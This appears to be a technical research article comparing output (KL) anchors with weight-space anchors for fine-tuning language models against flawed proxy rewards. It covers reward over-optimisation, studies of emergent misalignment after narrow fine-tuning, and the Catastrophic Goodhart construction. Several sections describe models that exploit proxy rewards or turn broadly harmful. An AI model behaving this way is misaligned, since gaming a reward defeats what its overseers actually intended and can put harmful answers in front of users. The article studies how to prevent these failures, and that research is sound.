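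This result can fail in practice for two reasons. First, a correlation measured across many prompts may mostly reflect that some prompts are hard and earn low scores from both rewards. Within each prompt, where the model makes its choices, the two rewards could be unrelated or even opposed. Second, a positive covariance determines only the sign of the first small step's effect on the true reward. The true reward curves, as it did for summary length, so a direction that helps at first can do harm further out.

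### Prompts that the output anchor does not cover

So far the output anchor has done better. Its weakness is that it let the model move a long way (7.07 in the table) in a direction that hardly matters on the training prompts but may matter a great deal on others.

Suppose some prompts outside the training set have a sensitivity of 1 in both directions. The divergence on those prompts is half the squared weight distance, which is about 25 nats under the output anchor and 0.005 nats under the weight anchor. The 25 is well beyond the range where the quadratic formula is accurate, so it indicates only that the divergence is very large.

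The weight anchor gives protection here, but that protection is limited. If the uncovered prompts had a sensitivity of 10,000 in the first direction, the move of 0.1 in that direction would produce 50 nats.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general bound on weight movement. If a small step changes the outputs by at most K nats, and the sensitivity is at least μ in every direction the step uses, then the weights move by at most about √(2K/μ). With K = 0.5 and μ = 0.01, the limit is 10, and the weights in the example move 7.07. With the same K and μ at one in a million, the limit is 1,000. How tightly a KL budget limits weight movement therefore depends on the least sensitive direction the step uses. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) finds that the Fisher information is low-dimensional when models train on checked answers, which would leave most directions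 with very little sensitivity.

It is harder to establish whether reinforcement learning moves the weights in those directions. Zhu and colleagues compared the weights that changed during training with the "principal" weights, which are the largest entries of each matrix after it is reduced to its main singular directions. The changes fell on principal weights less often than chance would predict. The researchers then rotated some layers without changing the model's function and trained it again. The overlap with an ordinary run's updates fell to chance level in the rotated layers but stayed high in the others, so the layout of the starting weights evidently affects which weights change.

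They take this to mean that training follows the low-curvature route that a KL limit favours. Their other experiments fit this interpretation. Training only the principal half of the weights gave the slowest progress, while training the other weights together with the smallest ones closely matched full training. PiSSA, a LoRA variant that targets the principal directions, often collapsed early at higher learning rates.

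But principal weights are a stand-in for sensitive ones, chosen because measuring curvature directly on long chains of reasoning takes too much compute. Shiromani's Fisher measurements point to the opposite conclusion, because they show that the changes to individual weights in reinforcement learning updates add up. An update can avoid every individually sensitive weight and still follow a sensitive combination of the others.

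### Using both anchors

With both penalties, training in a flat direction stops at g/(βf + λ). The output term dominates where f is larger than λ/β, and the weight term dominates where f is smaller. In the table, β stays at 0.141 and a weight anchor of increasing strength is added.

| λ | Divergence on training prompts (nats) | Divergence on uncovered prompts (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | True reward if the sensitive direction is harmful | True reward if the insensitive direction is harmful |
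|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 25 | 0.141 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.34 | 8.6 | 0.112 | −0.029 | +0.029 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.079 | −0.062 | +0.062 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.071 | −0.069 | +0.069 |

A λ of 0.01 is a thousandth of the strength needed when the weight anchor is used alone. It cuts the divergence on uncovered prompts from about 25 nats to 0.39, but also removes nearly half the gain in proxy reward.

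Raising β alone to 1.14 would also give 0.39 nats, but it would reduce the gain in proxy reward to 0.018. A larger β shrinks the move in every flat direction by the same factor, including the sensitive direction, where the weights had hardly moved. The added weight anchor acts almost entirely on the direction in which the weights had moved too far.

The last two columns show another drawback of the weight anchor. Once it suppresses the insensitive direction, that direction no longer offsets the sensitive one, and the true reward again depends on which of them is harmful. No λ in this example both protects the uncovered prompts and preserves the even split. The weight anchor is for prompts that nobody thought to include, so a team that can add the uncovered prompts to the penalty would do better to add them. Giving them the same weight as the training prompts raises the insensitive direction's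 total sensitivity from 0.01 to 1.01 and cuts the weight movement there from 7.07 to 0.07, without a weight anchor.

### The anchors as gradient steps

The gradient is the direction that raises the reward fastest per unit of weight distance. The natural gradient, F⁻¹g, raises it fastest per nat of divergence, where g is now the vector of slopes and F the whole Fisher matrix. In flat directions the anchors stop at

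- weight anchor: g/λ
- output anchor: F⁻¹g/β
- both: (βF + λI)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix.

A run with a weight anchor therefore ends where one long step of ordinary gradient ascent would end, and a run with an output anchor ends where one long natural-gradient step would. Benjamin and colleagues derive the natural gradient this way, by replacing the objective with a linear approximation and the KL penalty with a quadratic one. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) uses the same argument to show that each round of PPO with a KL penalty is approximately one natural-gradient step. PPO's steps accumulate because the reference changes each round, whereas a whole run with a fixed anchor amounts to a single step.

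Research on bad natural-gradient steps is therefore relevant to anchors. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) warns that the natural gradient is reliable only over a short distance, because it defines the best direction but not how far to go. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* adds that very small eigenvalues of F can produce "very large and very poor" updates. Scaling down the whole step is too crude a remedy because it also shortens the step in directions where its size was already sensible, as happened with β = 1.14.

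The usual remedy is damping, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix to F before inverting it. The formula for both anchors does this, with damping of λ/β. *The cost of useful natural gradient updates* (2026) shows that small Fisher eigenvalues can also make the undamped direction hard to recover from samples, and that damping removes this difficulty by raising every eigenvalue to at least the damping value. Output anchors also rely on sampled responses, so their pull is probably least certain in the directions where they restrain the weights least.

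### Published methods that penalise both distances

*Amortized Proximal Optimization* (Bae, Vicol and colleagues, 2022) builds an optimiser that combines the two anchors. At each step, the ideal update minimises the loss on the current batch plus penalties on the change in predictions for other data and on the change in weights. With a linear approximation to the loss and a quadratic one to the change in predictions, the update is the gradient multiplied by the inverse of (λ_F G + λ_W I), where λ_F and λ_W are the strengths of the two penalties. When the penalty on predictions is a KL divergence, G is the Fisher matrix, and the formula matches the one for both anchors.

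Solving this problem at every step would be slow, so the method learns settings, such as the learning rate, that make an ordinary update rule do well on the combined objective. If the rule can multiply the gradient by any matrix, the best matrix under these approximations is provably the one above.

They illustrate each penalty by fitting a curve to a single new data point. With only the weight penalty, the network makes the smallest weight change that fits the point, which shifts the whole curve and overwrites its other predictions. With only the prediction penalty, it forms a narrow spike at the new point and leaves nearby predictions unimproved. With both, it adjusts the curve locally and improves the nearby predictions too. The first failure resembles the case where the weight change allowed by the weight anchor goes in a sensitive direction. The second differs from the 25-nat failure,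 since the spike changes too little away from the new point, but it also comes from not restraining the weights.

*Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (2023) derives a similar objective from Bayesian statistics. It starts with a prior belief about the weights and updates it using a chosen set of "context points", inputs on which the network's function should look plausible. The resulting objective explicitly penalizes both the weights and the function. The context points determine where the function penalty applies, as coverage does for an output anchor, and the prior on the weights applies everywhere else.

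Neither method addresses faulty rewards. Bae and colleagues tested theirs on regression, images and translation. Their penalties are measured from the current weights at each step, so they limit how fast the model changes but not how much it changes in total. Their results support the claim that the two penalties have different effects, but offer no evidence about reward exploitation.

### How the optimiser and the length of the run change the answer

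The stopping points assume that training runs to convergence. Under an output anchor, plain gradient ascent approaches the limit in each direction at a rate proportional to βf, so the insensitive direction takes 10,000 times as long as the sensitive one. With a step size of 0.01, the sensitive direction settles within a few dozen steps. After 10,000 steps, the insensitive direction has reached 0.93, compared with a limit of 7.07, and the divergence on the uncovered prompts is about 0.44 nats, compared with 25 at convergence.

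This is close to the result with λ = 0.01 because stopping plain gradient ascent early acts like a weight anchor, here also of strength 0.01. An output-anchored run of ordinary length may therefore already have a weak, unintended weight anchor. Training for longer weakens this anchor, even though the KL on the training prompts has almost levelled off.

Optimisers that speed up movement in insensitive directions remove this protection sooner. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) analyses the extreme case, a language model trained with natural-gradient updates and a penalty on output change from a checkpoint. Close to the checkpoint, the update makes the penalty pull on the weights equally in all directions, as a plain squared-distance penalty would. The penalty still measures outputs, so the stopping point is unchanged, but the weights now reach it as quickly along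 insensitive directions as along the rest.

The optimiser can also change where training with a weight anchor stops if the anchor is a separate step that the optimiser does not rescale, as in the version of L2-SP recommended for Adam. With natural-gradient updates, training would then stop at F⁻¹g/λ, as it does with an output anchor. Adam's stopping point falls between those of plain gradient ascent and natural-gradient updates. When noise dominates a weight's gradient, Adam's divisor is roughly proportional to √f, so output movement grows with √f instead of f. If the two directions were individual weights, output would move 100 times as far in the sensitive direction as in the other, compared with 10,000 times as far under plain gradient ascent. The sensitive direction would still account for 99.99% of the divergence, so the true reward would hardly change.

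### Small moves and shared axes

A move of half a nat is already large for a quadratic formula. For the single-weight summariser with a = 0.1 and β = 0.141, the formula gives a weight of 1.41, which happens to be exactly right for a logistic model. But it gives a divergence of 0.25 nats and a proxy reward gain of 0.071, when the true figures are 0.20 and 0.061. For larger moves, the exact optimum for an output anchor is a better guide.

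Treating directions one at a time also requires that moving along one does not change the slope along another. If the proxy is completely flat, the axes of the Fisher matrix always meet this condition. If the proxy curves in some directions, its axes may differ from those of the Fisher matrix, and the stopping points become (H + λI)⁻¹g and (H + βF)⁻¹g, where H is the matrix of h values. An output anchor can then let the model move along a flat direction and a curved one together if their effects on the training outputs partly cancel, which examining each direction separately would miss.

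### When the slope is zero

A flat direction can also have no slope. The reward still varies between responses, but that variation is unrelated to this direction, so a is zero and both formulas put the stopping point at the start. However, each batch contains a limited number of responses, so chance gives its gradient a small slope one way or the other, which moves the weights at random.

An anchor makes the weights settle into a cloud around the start instead of drifting in a random walk. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes this behaviour near an optimum as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a spring attached, whose long-run distribution is normal. With step size η and spring strength k, the variance of x is about η/(2k) times the variance of the gradient. The variance of a reward gradient is roughly σ²f/B, where B is the batch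 size.

Under a weight anchor, k is λ, so the variance of x is ησ²f/(2λB), which grows with the sensitivity f. Under an output anchor, k is βf, so the sensitivity cancels and the weights spread equally in every direction. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) describes the same result for ordinary training. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, the spread is about equal in all directions except those where the curvature is very large for the learning rate.

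With σ² = 0.02, a step size of 0.01 and 100 responses per batch, noise alone produces an average of 0.1 nats in the sensitive direction after 1,000 steps with no anchor, and the figure keeps rising. The output anchor holds it at about 0.0004 nats and the weight anchor at about 0.0005. Noise is as likely to help as to harm, so on average it has no first-order effect on the true reward. It can degrade a model's abilities over a long run, but it doesn't steer the model toward the proxy's errors as a slope does.

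The spring picture is an approximation. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) points out that real gradient noise varies with direction and position, and that training can get stuck along directions where the loss doesn't change.

Plain gradient ascent never moves along a direction whose sensitivity is exactly zero on the training prompts, because that direction has no slope and no noise, so it doesn't affect uncovered prompts either. The exposed directions have a small, nonzero sensitivity f and a steady slope. The output anchor's limit on movement along them, a/(β√f), grows as f shrinks.

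## What experiments comparing the anchors have found

The calculation for small moves gives two testable predictions. If the proxy's errors lie in a direction that strongly affects the outputs, a weight anchor should end with a lower true reward than an output anchor that allows the same KL. If the errors appear mainly on prompts outside the training set, an output anchor computed only on training prompts should do worse. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that trains against a faulty reward under both kinds of anchor, matches their strengths and compares the true reward, but several studies come close enough to be informative.

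### What a fair comparison requires

Any anchor looks safe if it is strong enough, because a model that barely changes cannot exploit the proxy much. Two anchors can be compared only at strengths where training has progressed about equally far, measured in practice by proxy reward or KL on the training prompts. The better anchor is then the one with the higher true reward on a set of prompts that includes some the output anchor did not cover.

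Matching the anchors on proxy reward instead of KL can change the result. In the example with two flat directions, both anchors used 0.5 nats of KL. Matching the output anchor to the weight anchor on proxy reward instead requires β = 0.2, which uses only 0.25 nats. In the softened version of the example, the true reward then rises by 0.025 instead of 0.035. A study should therefore run each anchor at several strengths and compare the whole curves.

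The optimiser, learning rate and number of steps also have to be the same across runs, because each limits how far the model moves even without an anchor. Testing five strengths of each anchor with three random seeds, plus three runs without an anchor, takes 33 runs. It would help to plant known flaws in the proxy reward, such as a bonus for length and another for a habit that raises the reward only on rare prompts, so that the experimenter can tell which error each anchor restrained.

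Some studies do this well for output anchors alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained models against a proxy reward model, scored them with a separate "gold" reward model and plotted the gold score against KL. At a given KL, the gold score was the same whatever the strength of the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. In that setting, it evidently limited how far the model moved without changing the direction.

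The same kind of plot can also show that methods differ. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested a method that keeps the model to responses the reward model can judge reliably. The method avoided over-optimisation even at large KL, whereas runs with a KL penalty began to over-optimise at smaller KL. Ackermann and colleagues also plot gold reward against KL, to compare a penalty on the reward gradient with the usual KL penalty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) swept the KL weight from 0.001 to 0.1, scored the results with a stronger judge and found similar exploitation at every weight.

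None of these comparisons includes a weight anchor, which may be partly due to habit. Lambert notes that much of the research on reinforcement learning from human feedback is about how best to use a "KL budget", and a researcher who starts from that question has little reason to try a penalty on the weights.

### Interpolation against penalties applied during training

The broadest comparison of the two kinds of anchor is still the one by Lin and colleagues from 2023. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, by rejection sampling. In each round, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model trains on those responses. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation got steadily worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

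One study compared L1 and L2 penalties toward the initial weights, LoRA, early stopping, a moving average of the weights, and interpolation between the initial and final weights. On the output side, it tested distillation, which here penalises the squared difference between the new and old output probabilities. Every method reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. In the settings tested, interpolation retained more ability for a given reward than nearly all the other methods.

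The study compared whole trade-off curves, so its result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of anchor strength. However, the curves plot retained ability against a reward model's score, so reward gained through exploitation counts as a benefit. An anchor that removed only that reward would appear to perform worse. The study provides good evidence about forgetting but almost none about flat reward directions.

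In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Lin and colleagues moved Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model already trained on preferences, part of the way back to its starting weights, with a different ratio for each third of the layers. GPT-4 judged the model's answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, and its win rate rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. A second model's win rate rose from 11.3% to 11.5%. The standard error of such a win rate is about one percentage point, so both increases could be noise. The results do suggest that a model can move part of the way back to its starting weights without losing quality.

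Averaging only the lowest 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers with their initial values increased both the retained abilities and the reward. Some of the movement in those layers had therefore not increased even the proxy reward. It may have been drift in directions where the reward is flat, which either kind of anchor would have reduced.

They also tried replaying old data instead. Even with up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data, replay did worse than interpolation on two of three benchmarks. The replayed text covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining set. This result fits the argument for acting on the weights when nobody can list the prompts that need protection, although replay trained the model on the old text rather than penalizing change on it.

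### LoRA with and without the KL penalty

Sun and colleagues used a measure closer to true reward. They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO against a reward model, then had a pool of other language models compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The starting model won 37.0% of these comparisons. The model won 46.7% after LoRA training with the standard KL penalty and 48.2% after LoRA training without any penalty.

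Testing their suggestion that LoRA makes the penalty unnecessary requires repeating the two runs, with and without the penalty, using full fine-tuning. They say they lacked the hardware for this. Their only full fine-tuning result comes from a checkpoint that another group released, which was trained with a penalty and for fewer steps.

The 1.5-point difference is also less certain than it looks. The reported standard errors are 0.1 or less, but they come from three training runs per setting, and the choice of 805 test instructions alone gives a single win rate a standard error of about 1.8 points. Using the same instructions for both models cancels some of that error, but probably not enough to make the difference convincing.

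Their other penalties suggest that the anchor was too weak to matter, which is a simpler explanation. All the LoRA runs with a penalty used β = 0.02, and the reported results are from 100 steps.

| Penalty, computed on each sampled token | Win rate |
|---|---|
| KL (k1) | 46.7% |
| Squared error (k2) | 47.1% |
| KL with negative values set to zero | 47.5% |
| None | 48.2% |
| k3 | 49.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 49.8% |

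The k3 estimator did well here even though it was placed inside the reward, a placement that caused partial or complete collapse in later work. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with the average of the two. In the form used here, its penalty for a token never exceeds ½ log 2, or about 0.35, however much more likely that token has become. The most successful penalty therefore hardly restrains large changes. These results don't show that LoRA was restraining them instead.

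One of their findings does bear on exploitation. PPO made the model's answers less factual, and LoRA largely prevented this. When a reward model does not check facts, accuracy can fall while the score rises, which is the kind of harm an anchor is supposed to limit. The missing full fine-tuning run weakens this result too, since the released checkpoint may differ in other ways.

The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at very low rank, perhaps because such training needs little capacity. Low rank therefore does little to limit what the model can learn.

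Rank can still affect stability. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems with checked answers. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1, 77.3% at rank 32 and 73.1% at rank 64, then fell to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Larger batches did not prevent the collapse and made it start at a lower rank. The sweep used one seed and one training recipe, and the near-zero scores reflect failed runs rather than successful exploits. The results do show that "LoRA" covers a wide range of anchors, some of which may not constrain the model at all.

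### Penalising change in internal features

A network's features, the numbers its layers compute from an input, lie between its weights and its outputs. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023), Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues compared L2-SP with a penalty on changes in features. Their penalty, LDIFS, is the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned models' features on the training images, taken from several layers. They tested both penalties by fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text, separately on ten image-classification tasks.

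To measure forgetting, they trained a linear classifier on the fine-tuned model's features for each of the other tasks and compared its accuracy with the accuracy obtained from the original features. The table averages their published figures over the ten tasks. All three methods start with a linear classifier already fitted to the new task.

| Method | Accuracy on the new task | Average change on other tasks |
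|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 91.6% | −2.6 points |
| L2-SP | 90.7% | +0.3 points |
| LDIFS | 91.7% | +0.9 points |

Models fine-tuned with LDIFS forgot less than those fine-tuned with L2-SP on eight of the ten tasks and learned the new task better on nine. The penalty strengths were not matched exactly, but that matters little here, because a weaker L2-SP penalty would have let the model learn more and presumably forget more. Matching the two methods on new-task accuracy should therefore widen the gap in forgetting. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned nine image models on ImageNet, LDIFS again did better than L2-SP on both measures for all nine.

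Consistent with the theory, models trained with LDIFS ended further from their starting weights than those trained with L2-SP, but their features stayed closer to those of the starting model. Like an output anchor, the feature penalty let the weights move where movement had little effect on the features.

In one experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues computed the LDIFS penalty only on satellite photographs, yet the features also stayed close to the originals on traffic signs and everyday objects, which the theory did not guarantee. This is encouraging for any anchor computed on a narrow range of inputs, but LDIFS preserves features at several layers, which record far more than a final prediction does. A change in weights that doesn't affect the final prediction may still alter an early layer, so LDIFS leaves fewer directions in weight space unconstrained than an anchor on final predictions would.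 Preserving only the last layer's features did not work well.

As in the original L2-SP experiments, the training labels were correct, so the model had no flawed objective to exploit. A later paper, *Proxy-FDA*, argues that matching weights or features point by point can be too strict, and proposes preserving the relations between neighbouring images instead.

### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

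Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is useful for studying anchors because the unwanted change appears on prompts unlike those used in training, and an output anchor may not cover those prompts.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026, *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*) tried several defences while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using rank-32 LoRA, on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, and on insecure code. A language model judged the answers to 24 general questions (8 in three formats) and to held-out questions from the training subject. An answer counted as misaligned if it was both harmful and coherent.

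In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, and the second is the percentage to questions in the training subject. A defence that only stops misalignment from spreading beyond the training subject would lower the first number without changing the second.

| Method | Legal | Medical | Security | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 | 4.0 / 51.6 |
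| KL penalty on training examples | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 |
| LDIFS on training examples | 26.8 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 17.7 | 3.6 / 53.0 |
| Original model's answers to general prompts, mixed in | 1.3 / 22.5 | 4.9 / 52.2 | 0.6 / 17.7 | 0.7 / 54.1 |

The KL penalty cut the broad rate by about 91% on every dataset, while LDIFS hardly changed it. But the KL penalty also cut misbehaviour in the training subject by between 31% and 62%, which means that the model had learned less of what it was trained on. LDIFS, at the strength chosen, hardly affected that learning. Kaczér and colleagues chose each anchor's strength by testing several values, but they did not match the two anchors on how much the model learned. The difference in the broad rate is therefore not, by itself, a strong case for anchoring outputs instead of features.

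A more basic reason to doubt that the KL penalty was selective is that it was computed on the training examples. Suppose one model gives bad legal advice but is otherwise normal, while another gives the same bad legal advice and is harmful everywhere. Their divergences on the legal examples are identical, so a penalty computed on those examples discourages both equally, relative to leaving the model unchanged, and cannot favour the first over the second.

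Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that was better aligned on general questions at a similar or lower training loss. Changing the schedule evidently did not let the model learn the narrow behaviour without the broad one. An unregularised run stopped early enough to match the KL run's 8.7% on legal questions might also have had a low rate on general questions.

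The last row of the table comes much closer to a fair test. Kaczér and colleagues had the original model answer general prompts and mixed these answers into the training data as an extra 5%. The expected loss on these answers equals KL(π₀‖π) on those prompts plus a constant, so this method is in effect an output anchor with wider coverage. The models misbehaved in the training subject as often as with no defence, or slightly more often, but broad misbehaviour fell by 75% on the medical data and by 83% to 98% on the other datasets.

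The model could learn the narrow data equally well with or without the broad change, so the training objective was almost flat in that direction. Anchoring the outputs on general prompts prevented the broad change with little loss in learning the narrow data. The theory predicts this result when a team adds the uncovered prompts to the penalty, although the objective here was imitation rather than a proxy reward, and each figure comes from a single run.

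The KL penalty on training examples also hindered learning on harmless tasks. In one, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions whose operators had been redefined, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% on the three versions with changed operators. With the KL penalty, the scores were 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. LDIFS scored about as well as ordinary fine-tuning, another sign that it constrained the model only weakly.

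On reading-comprehension questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalty did no harm. The original model scored 0%, ordinary fine-tuning 41.6% and fine-tuning with the penalty 44.6%, and the improvement held across several seeds. The answers are passages copied from a supplied text, so the original model may already have given the right words a reasonable probability, despite never producing an exact match. With redefined operators, the original model gives the right answer a very low probability. An output anchor penalizes such a useful reversal as it would an exploit, since both make a formerly unlikely answer common.

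Only one experiment, a small one, used reinforcement learning. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with β = 0.1. With 100 test problems, the three-point difference could easily be chance. The experiment measured correctness, so it shows that the model can still learn from reward under the penalty, but it doesn't show whether the penalty prevents the model from exploiting the reward.

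In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the broad rates depend on the questions, the judge and the score thresholds. Using 3,202 test items across eight kinds of misbehaviour, they found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. A fall from 25% to 2% is probably too large to be an artefact of the questions, and Kaczér and colleagues report that a second judge ranked the methods in the same order on a subset. Differences of a point or two are less reliable.

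### Does a tight weight constraint favour broad changes?

None of those defences limited the weights beyond the LoRA that every run shared. A stricter weight anchor might have encouraged broader harm. Kaczér and colleagues summarise work by Soligo and others, which found that a model needs a smaller weight update to become harmful in general than to become harmful in only one subject. If so, L2-SP would favour the broad change, since a solution at half the weight distance incurs a quarter of the penalty.

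FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested a related idea in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025). It hypothesised that a LoRA with limited capacity cannot build new features for writing insecure code, and instead amplifies something the model already has, such as a malicious character who would write such code. If so, broad misbehaviour should peak at intermediate ranks, because at very low ranks the model would learn too little for this to happen, and at very high ranks it could learn the task itself without changing character.

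The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds per rank. On average, broad misbehaviour was low at the smallest ranks, peaked near rank 50 and then fell, as predicted. But the rates were only around 2%, or 20 misaligned answers in a thousand, with a standard error of more than four answers. Most of the effect came from two questions, one asking for the model's wish and the other for a way to make money quickly. Some other questions showed different patterns.

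The fall at high ranks has another possible cause. Models that learned the task better answered ordinary questions with code more often. The judge tended to mark those answers as incoherent, and incoherent answers did not count as misaligned. Better learning could therefore have lowered the measured rate of misalignment without making the model safer. For ranks above 192, the researchers also stored the model at 4-bit precision to save memory, so rank was not the only thing that changed. They could not run full fine-tuning, the natural end point of the sweep.

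Results at very low ranks fit the hypothesis poorly. Kaczér and colleagues cite studies that consistently produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 LoRA in only a few layers, in models as small as half a billion parameters. Those studies used different training data, so they don't directly contradict the sweep, but they show that a very low rank doesn't prevent emergent misalignment.

The sweep also doesn't compare ranks at equal fit, since the loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as rank increased. A cleaner experiment would stop each run at the same held-out loss and then compare the broad rates. If the peak remained, that would be evidence that a constraint on weights can steer training into a flat direction as well as limit how far it goes. For now the hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A team that uses low-rank LoRA as its only anchor should still test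 the model on subjects far from its training data, because a low-rank update can still affect every answer.

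## How a proxy reward can still be exploited under an output anchor

An output anchor limits the average divergence on the training prompts. A model can still exploit the proxy reward if the proxy becomes inaccurate well within that limit, if it is wrong by a huge amount on a few responses, if small changes in action add up, or if the harm occurs where the penalty has no effect. None of the studies below included a weight anchor, so any statement here about whether one would have helped is an inference.

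### Over-optimisation within the KL budget

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper that used GPT-3 models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its responses with the gold model.

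The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and constants A and B fitted to each proxy, the gain in gold score was close to

- d(A − B log d) for reinforcement learning
- d(A − Bd) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies had a smaller B, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

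The reinforcement learning curve has a broad peak. Stopping at half the peak's KL loses about 5% of the gain, and continuing to twice the peak's KL loses about 8%. The whole gain is gone at 7.4 times the peak's KL. A team therefore doesn't need to find the peak exactly, but neither the proxy score nor the KL curve shows where it is.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. Those with a penalty reached a higher proxy score at the same KL, as the small-move calculation predicts, but their gold score was not measurably higher, so the penalty worked only like early stopping.

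The comparison is also a rough test of the two anchors, because stopping an unpenalised run early works somewhat like a weight anchor. Interpreted that way, neither anchor gave better responses at equal KL. But the resemblance is loose under Adam, and Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

Later work supports the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

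The evidence on the penalty itself is more mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that it made no difference to exploitation. Ackermann and colleagues found that it worked reasonably well against learned reward models, though other methods did better.

The size of a sensible budget depends on how much preference data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each response's true reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy with KL budget K, informed by M comparisons, can gain at most

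σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, a budget above 13.3 nats is useless even if p = 1. With p = 0.01, the limit is 8.7 nats. Doubling the useful budget requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) fitted the best achievable gold score with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Because log M fitted almost as well (0.990), the evidence that the score grows slowly with M is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

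Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted 8,192 sampled responses per prompt instead of fine-tuning a language model against the proxies. The reweighting approximates the exact optimum under a KL penalty and showed the same slow growth, so better optimisation would not remove the limit.

A KL budget doesn't transfer between methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Within reinforcement learning, though, models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. The KL at which a small model peaks is therefore a reasonable first guess for a larger model trained by the same method on the same proxy, although the comparison covered only two sizes.

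The main remedy is more or fresher preference data. If a team splits a run into k rounds and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each, the fitted formula predicts an additional gain of B · d · log k. At the distance where the gain from a single round would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times that gain. This assumes that A and B stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up, which the paper that fitted the formula did not test.

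The gold score depends on the method as well as on the KL, so a weight anchor could in principle do better than the KL penalty. This would happen only if the proxy's errors lay in directions that barely affect the outputs.

### Rare responses with enormous errors

A reward has a heavy tail if the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Very high scores are then rare, but still common enough that a KL penalty can fail to prevent a policy from exploiting them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, then for any target average proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

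The construction takes all responses that score above some threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, for a constant c. It keeps the relative odds among those responses and scales down all the others slightly. Each boosted response scores at least t, so together they contribute at least c to the average score, whatever the threshold.

Suppose the reference model's chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Scores above t then average 1.5t. With c = 10, the results are

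| Threshold t | Chance under the reference model | Chance under the new policy | Gain in average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 |

Raising c to 1,000 at the last threshold gives a gain of 1,500 for 0.004 nats.

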